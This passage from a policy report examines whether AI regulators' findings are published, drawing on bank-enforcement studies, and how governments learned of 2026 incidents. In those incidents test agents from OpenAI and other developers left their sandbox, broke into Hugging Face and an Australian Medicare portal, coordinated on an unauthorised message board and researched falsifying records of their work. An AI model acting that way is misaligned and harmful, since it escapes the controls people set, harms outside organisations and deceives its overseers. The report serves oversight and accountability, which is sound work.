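Regulators issued more orders after 1989 and intervened sooner. The 2019 draft reports a fivefold increase in orders, but that figure is probably too high because some secret orders are missing from the data. The most persuasive result is that in counties with higher local newspaper circulation, regulators became 40 per cent more likely to issue an order and acted 31 per cent faster, according to Chicago Booth's account of the 2020 draft. The law changed everywhere at once, so the difference suggests that publicity itself had an effect.

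Publication also had drawbacks. According to the 2019 estimates, total deposits at banks under an order fell by between 3.2 and 7 per cent compared with the secret period. According to the 2020 estimates, these banks failed almost nine months earlier, even though their capital had improved. An early failure can save money if the bank would have failed anyway, but some banks might have recovered if depositors had stayed. Later work described in Chicago Booth's *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* found that deposits came back after an order ended, but that publication also made deposits less stable at neighbouring banks.

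The orders also became 46 per cent longer, contained more standard wording and took another 5.5 years of education to understand. Regulators seem to have written them partly to protect themselves, which somewhat supports the argument about candour.

Regulators also relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble once orders were published, but the estimated size of this change differs between drafts of the study. In Kleymenova and Tomy's 2019 draft, banks with many bad loans were 1.27 times as likely as banks with few to receive an order before orders were published, and 1.81 times as likely afterwards. In the 2020 draft the figures were 1.48 and 1.75, which is half the increase. A similar shift would matter for AI, because a regulator that concentrates on public complaints could neglect the private information it was set up to collect.

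The effect of publication is hard to isolate, mainly because much else changed in 1989. Savings banks were collapsing, and the law that required publication also gave regulators stronger powers. In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) tested for the effects of the crisis and of competition from savings banks, and their results held. Counties with more newspapers may also differ from others in ways that affect supervision.

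The study can't show what would happen if regulators published companies' own reports. Bank supervisors publish the final order but not the findings behind it, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* explains, so bankers could still speak to examiners in private. The study therefore supports publishing an AI regulator's actions, especially because an order against a developer cannot set off a bank run. It doesn't show whether developers would write less frankly if the public could read their summaries.

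### What developers publish by choice

Some developers publish more than the law requires. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or escape its control, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR published its own review of the report, broadly agreeing with the conclusion but criticising parts of the argument.

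In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy of publishing a risk report, with redactions, every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must also review a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

These reports are more useful to outsiders than anything the states will release before the Illinois audits begin. They contain an argument that other researchers can challenge, and a reviewer who has read the full version can warn readers if the redacted passages would change their conclusions. But the developer chooses the reviewer, decides what to redact and can change the policy. A reviewer who works mainly from the developer's report may also miss whatever the developer did not know or did not write down. If Larkfield declared in its risk report that monitoring covered every agent, a reviewer could agree that this was a strong safeguard without learning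 about the cluster.

Publication also exposes a careful developer to criticism that a silent one avoids. A legal duty to publish a redacted risk report would remove this disadvantage and make it harder for any developer to claim that it customarily keeps such reports private.

### Between full publication and secrecy

A public pass or fail reveals the least. If Larkfield failed its audit, customers would know that something was wrong, but not whether it had left a fifth of its agents unmonitored or published a form late. A pass can be even less useful, as Facebook's favourable privacy assessment in 2017 showed. A separate verdict on each duty, like those in the EU's audits of online platforms, would tell readers much more while revealing hardly anything extra to attackers.

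Delayed release works well for security details that lose their value over time. By eighteen months after the audit, Larkfield should have closed the open connection and probably replaced the cluster, so it could publish the whole account. That would be too late for a customer deciding whether to buy the model, but people could still judge whether the state had acted. Some techniques for evading monitoring may still work on newer models, so an official should be able to extend the delay for particular passages. Without an extension, a passage should become public automatically.

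Legislators could read the reports in private, as members of the congressional intelligence committees read classified ones. Legislators can question an agency and cut its budget, but they could not tell voters what they had read, and few have staff who could interpret the results of a hacking test. It helps to include both parties, because the minority has a reason to ask why nothing happened. The eight New York legislators who will receive the annual report would be a sensible group to start with.

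Another option is to publish only the findings that a company fails to fix, as the American board that inspects company auditors does with some of its criticisms. Larkfield would then have a strong reason to install the software before the deadline. But a company that fixed its problems on time could keep even serious failures secret. The medical supplier whose records the agent copied would have a fair claim to know why, so findings about harm to outsiders should not be kept secret in this way.

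I would combine two of these designs, delayed release and publication of unfixed findings. Neither shows promptly whether officials are doing their jobs, so the regulator should also publish figures on its own work. If five developers file quarterly, it should receive 20 summaries a year. It might report that it received 19, an engineer read six, two led to questions, and one company had not answered after 200 days. New York's office could include such figures in its annual report without a new law. The figures would not help an attacker, and legislators could use them to question the office about the 13 summaries no engineer had read.

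## What did governments learn of the 2026 incidents, and when?

Governments learned of the known 2026 incidents late, and mostly because a developer or a victim chose to tell them. AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. California's reporting law was in force, but the office that receives the reports said the law did not cover the most serious of these attacks. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. The EU Code of Practice came closest to requiring a report, though it may not apply to unreleased models.

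### Four incidents

| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Developer told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Attack, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
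| Google model, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had done it. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and had left their isolated test environment to look for ways to cheat. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the connection the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face at once and told the public on 21 July.

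The Medicare breach came to light much more slowly. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on a portal for health insurance statistics and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The company discovered the breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time since the discovery "validating and investigating the facts".

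The report then moved slowly through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from official emails and text messages:

- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public at 2.42 am.
- **11 September:** Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email during a daily check.
- **15 September:** They confirm the flaw, rate the incident "low" in impact, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline.
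- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out.

The prime minister told the public on 24 September. A reporting deadline alone would not have prevented the delay inside the government. Officials who handle software flaws received the message and treated it as minor, which was reasonable given the data involved. But it took nine days for anyone responsible for AI safety to learn that an agent had broken into a government system by itself. A reporting law should specify which office receives reports and who else must see them.

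Less is clear about the other two cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Google confirmed its May incident in September, after a press report. The Ukrainian article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from bzh.life, says that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. It calls this the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's breaches seem to have begun a month earlier.

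### Which rules required a report?

Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises also counts. So does a model's deception of its developer, if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

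A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of the four incidents is known to have hurt anyone or caused damage anywhere near the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, says it is "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

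METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published 16 days after Snow spoke, makes the question harder. It found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own work, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the records examined. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the law's exception for tests probably does not apply. California's attorney general could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that cheating on a test does not show a higher risk of mass casualties. Both readings are defensible, and since the developer decides first whether to report, it can choose the one that does not require a report.

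New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in January 2027 but keep the injury thresholds, so a second Medicare breach next year would probably not require a report in any of the three states.

The EU Code of Practice requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was injured. Kodama and Chen also list deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must analyse the root cause.

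The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was launching that month, also took part. The duty to report is easier to establish for that model if it was already on sale in Europe. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August in any case.

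| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Disputed; the state says no | Probably no | Probably no |
| RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect |
| SB 315 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect |
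| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, if on sale in the EU | Doubtful: unreleased model, limited harm | Depends on the models' release and the severity |

OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. But a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report what they find, so legislators would need to add a deadline and a recipient for reports. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published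 recommendations for new legislation, which include continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

### How much time would a deadline have saved?

If OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 12 August, the first 55 days of Australia's 84-day wait passed before anyone at the company knew about it. A 72-hour deadline would have moved the notice from 10 September to 15 August, shortening the wait by 26 days to 58. California's 15-day limit would have shortened it by only 14 days.

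Faster detection would have saved more time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training. He said this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. One quick notice after a public scandal is weak evidence of lasting change, but it shows that such speed is possible.

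In the Hugging Face case, a deadline that began when OpenAI discovered the attack would have achieved almost nothing, because OpenAI told the victim the same day. A duty to report earlier warning signs could have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe three:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
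- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took it offline and restricted access, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

A 72-hour deadline running from 5 July would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have required one by 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An official who received the earlier report might have asked why OpenAI was restarting the tests. But she would have had only three days to understand the importance of what it described, which OpenAI's own incident leaders had not understood.

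### Could an audit or a quarterly report have shown the weakness?

A quarterly summary covering April to June would have arrived at about the right time. But SB 53 requires only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, so OpenAI could have left out the message board. Whoever wrote the summary might not have known about the board. The team that saw the activity in May had not made its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July incident. The summary could not have mentioned the Medicare breach, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it.

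An auditor who visited once a year would probably have missed the warning signs. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and the attack came 46 days later, on 11 July. An auditor visiting on a random day of the year would have had about a one in eight chance of arriving in that period.

An auditor would have had a better chance of finding the underlying weakness, which was that the agents in these tests ran without the automatic review system that OpenAI's products use to look for dangerous actions. After the attack, OpenAI ran that system on a set of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of their actions. An auditor could have compared the safeguards on products with those on internal tests at any time, much as Larkfield's auditor compared two lists of agents. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that stop a model from hacking, since it wanted to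 measure how well the model could hack, but that reason did not apply to monitoring what the agents did.

Under the Illinois rules, though, she would have to report the gap only if OpenAI's framework had promised such monitoring.

### What outside investigators could see at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days in late July and August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR concluded from these that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

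The investigators had much closer access than regulators get from a summary. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of records.

But OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could examine. The agreed period began on 26 June, which left out the warning signs in May. The scope also excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's response and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did in July but not why managers had failed to stop them. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of these limits and of the short time on site.

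OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that, in making some drafting decisions, it had considered the risk that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Any voluntary investigator would face this pressure.

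METR has since called for broader access in such investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A regulator could require all of this by law, but METR can investigate only if invited.

### What official inquiries obtained

The Australian parliament's committee on AI questioned Kwon in public on 6 October, less than two weeks after the prime minister's announcement. He said OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach without the company's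 email.

The hearing and later documents filled gaps in the government's first account. On 24 September ministers named three other websites the agent might have used, and the deputy prime minister said its activity there appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the three belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age later reported in a timeline that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

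On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages at a senator's request. They revealed the nine-day delay and showed that a Services Australia official had wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. He wrote this three days after the agency had taken the portal offline, when there was less reason to keep the flaw secret until it was fixed. Without the documents, Australians would have known how long OpenAI waited but much less about their government's delay.

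American inquiries had produced less public information by the autumn. California's August hearing established that the state's emergency office did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios. Later that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an investigation of several AI developers, according to Reuters. Hawley and the FTC can both seek records that METR did not see, but those records may stay confidential for months or years.

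### The limits of hindsight

Most of the dates come from the companies, and only OpenAI has published a detailed timeline. OpenAI therefore looks worse than a developer that found a similar breach and said little. Governments may also have received confidential reports that nobody has disclosed, so a company that appears to have stayed silent may have told a government privately.

The warning signs are also easier to recognise now than they were in May. OpenAI's staff presumably dealt with many other alerts that came to nothing, and if a rule had required a report on each, officials could have missed the important one. The number of reports such a rule would produce can't be estimated from the successful attacks alone. A three-month trial could count them. Developers would record every case in which an agent reached a system it should not have, and officials would check how many were worth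 reading.

The comparison also cannot include breaches that nobody has found. OpenAI is searching its records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so the search would not find earlier breaches.
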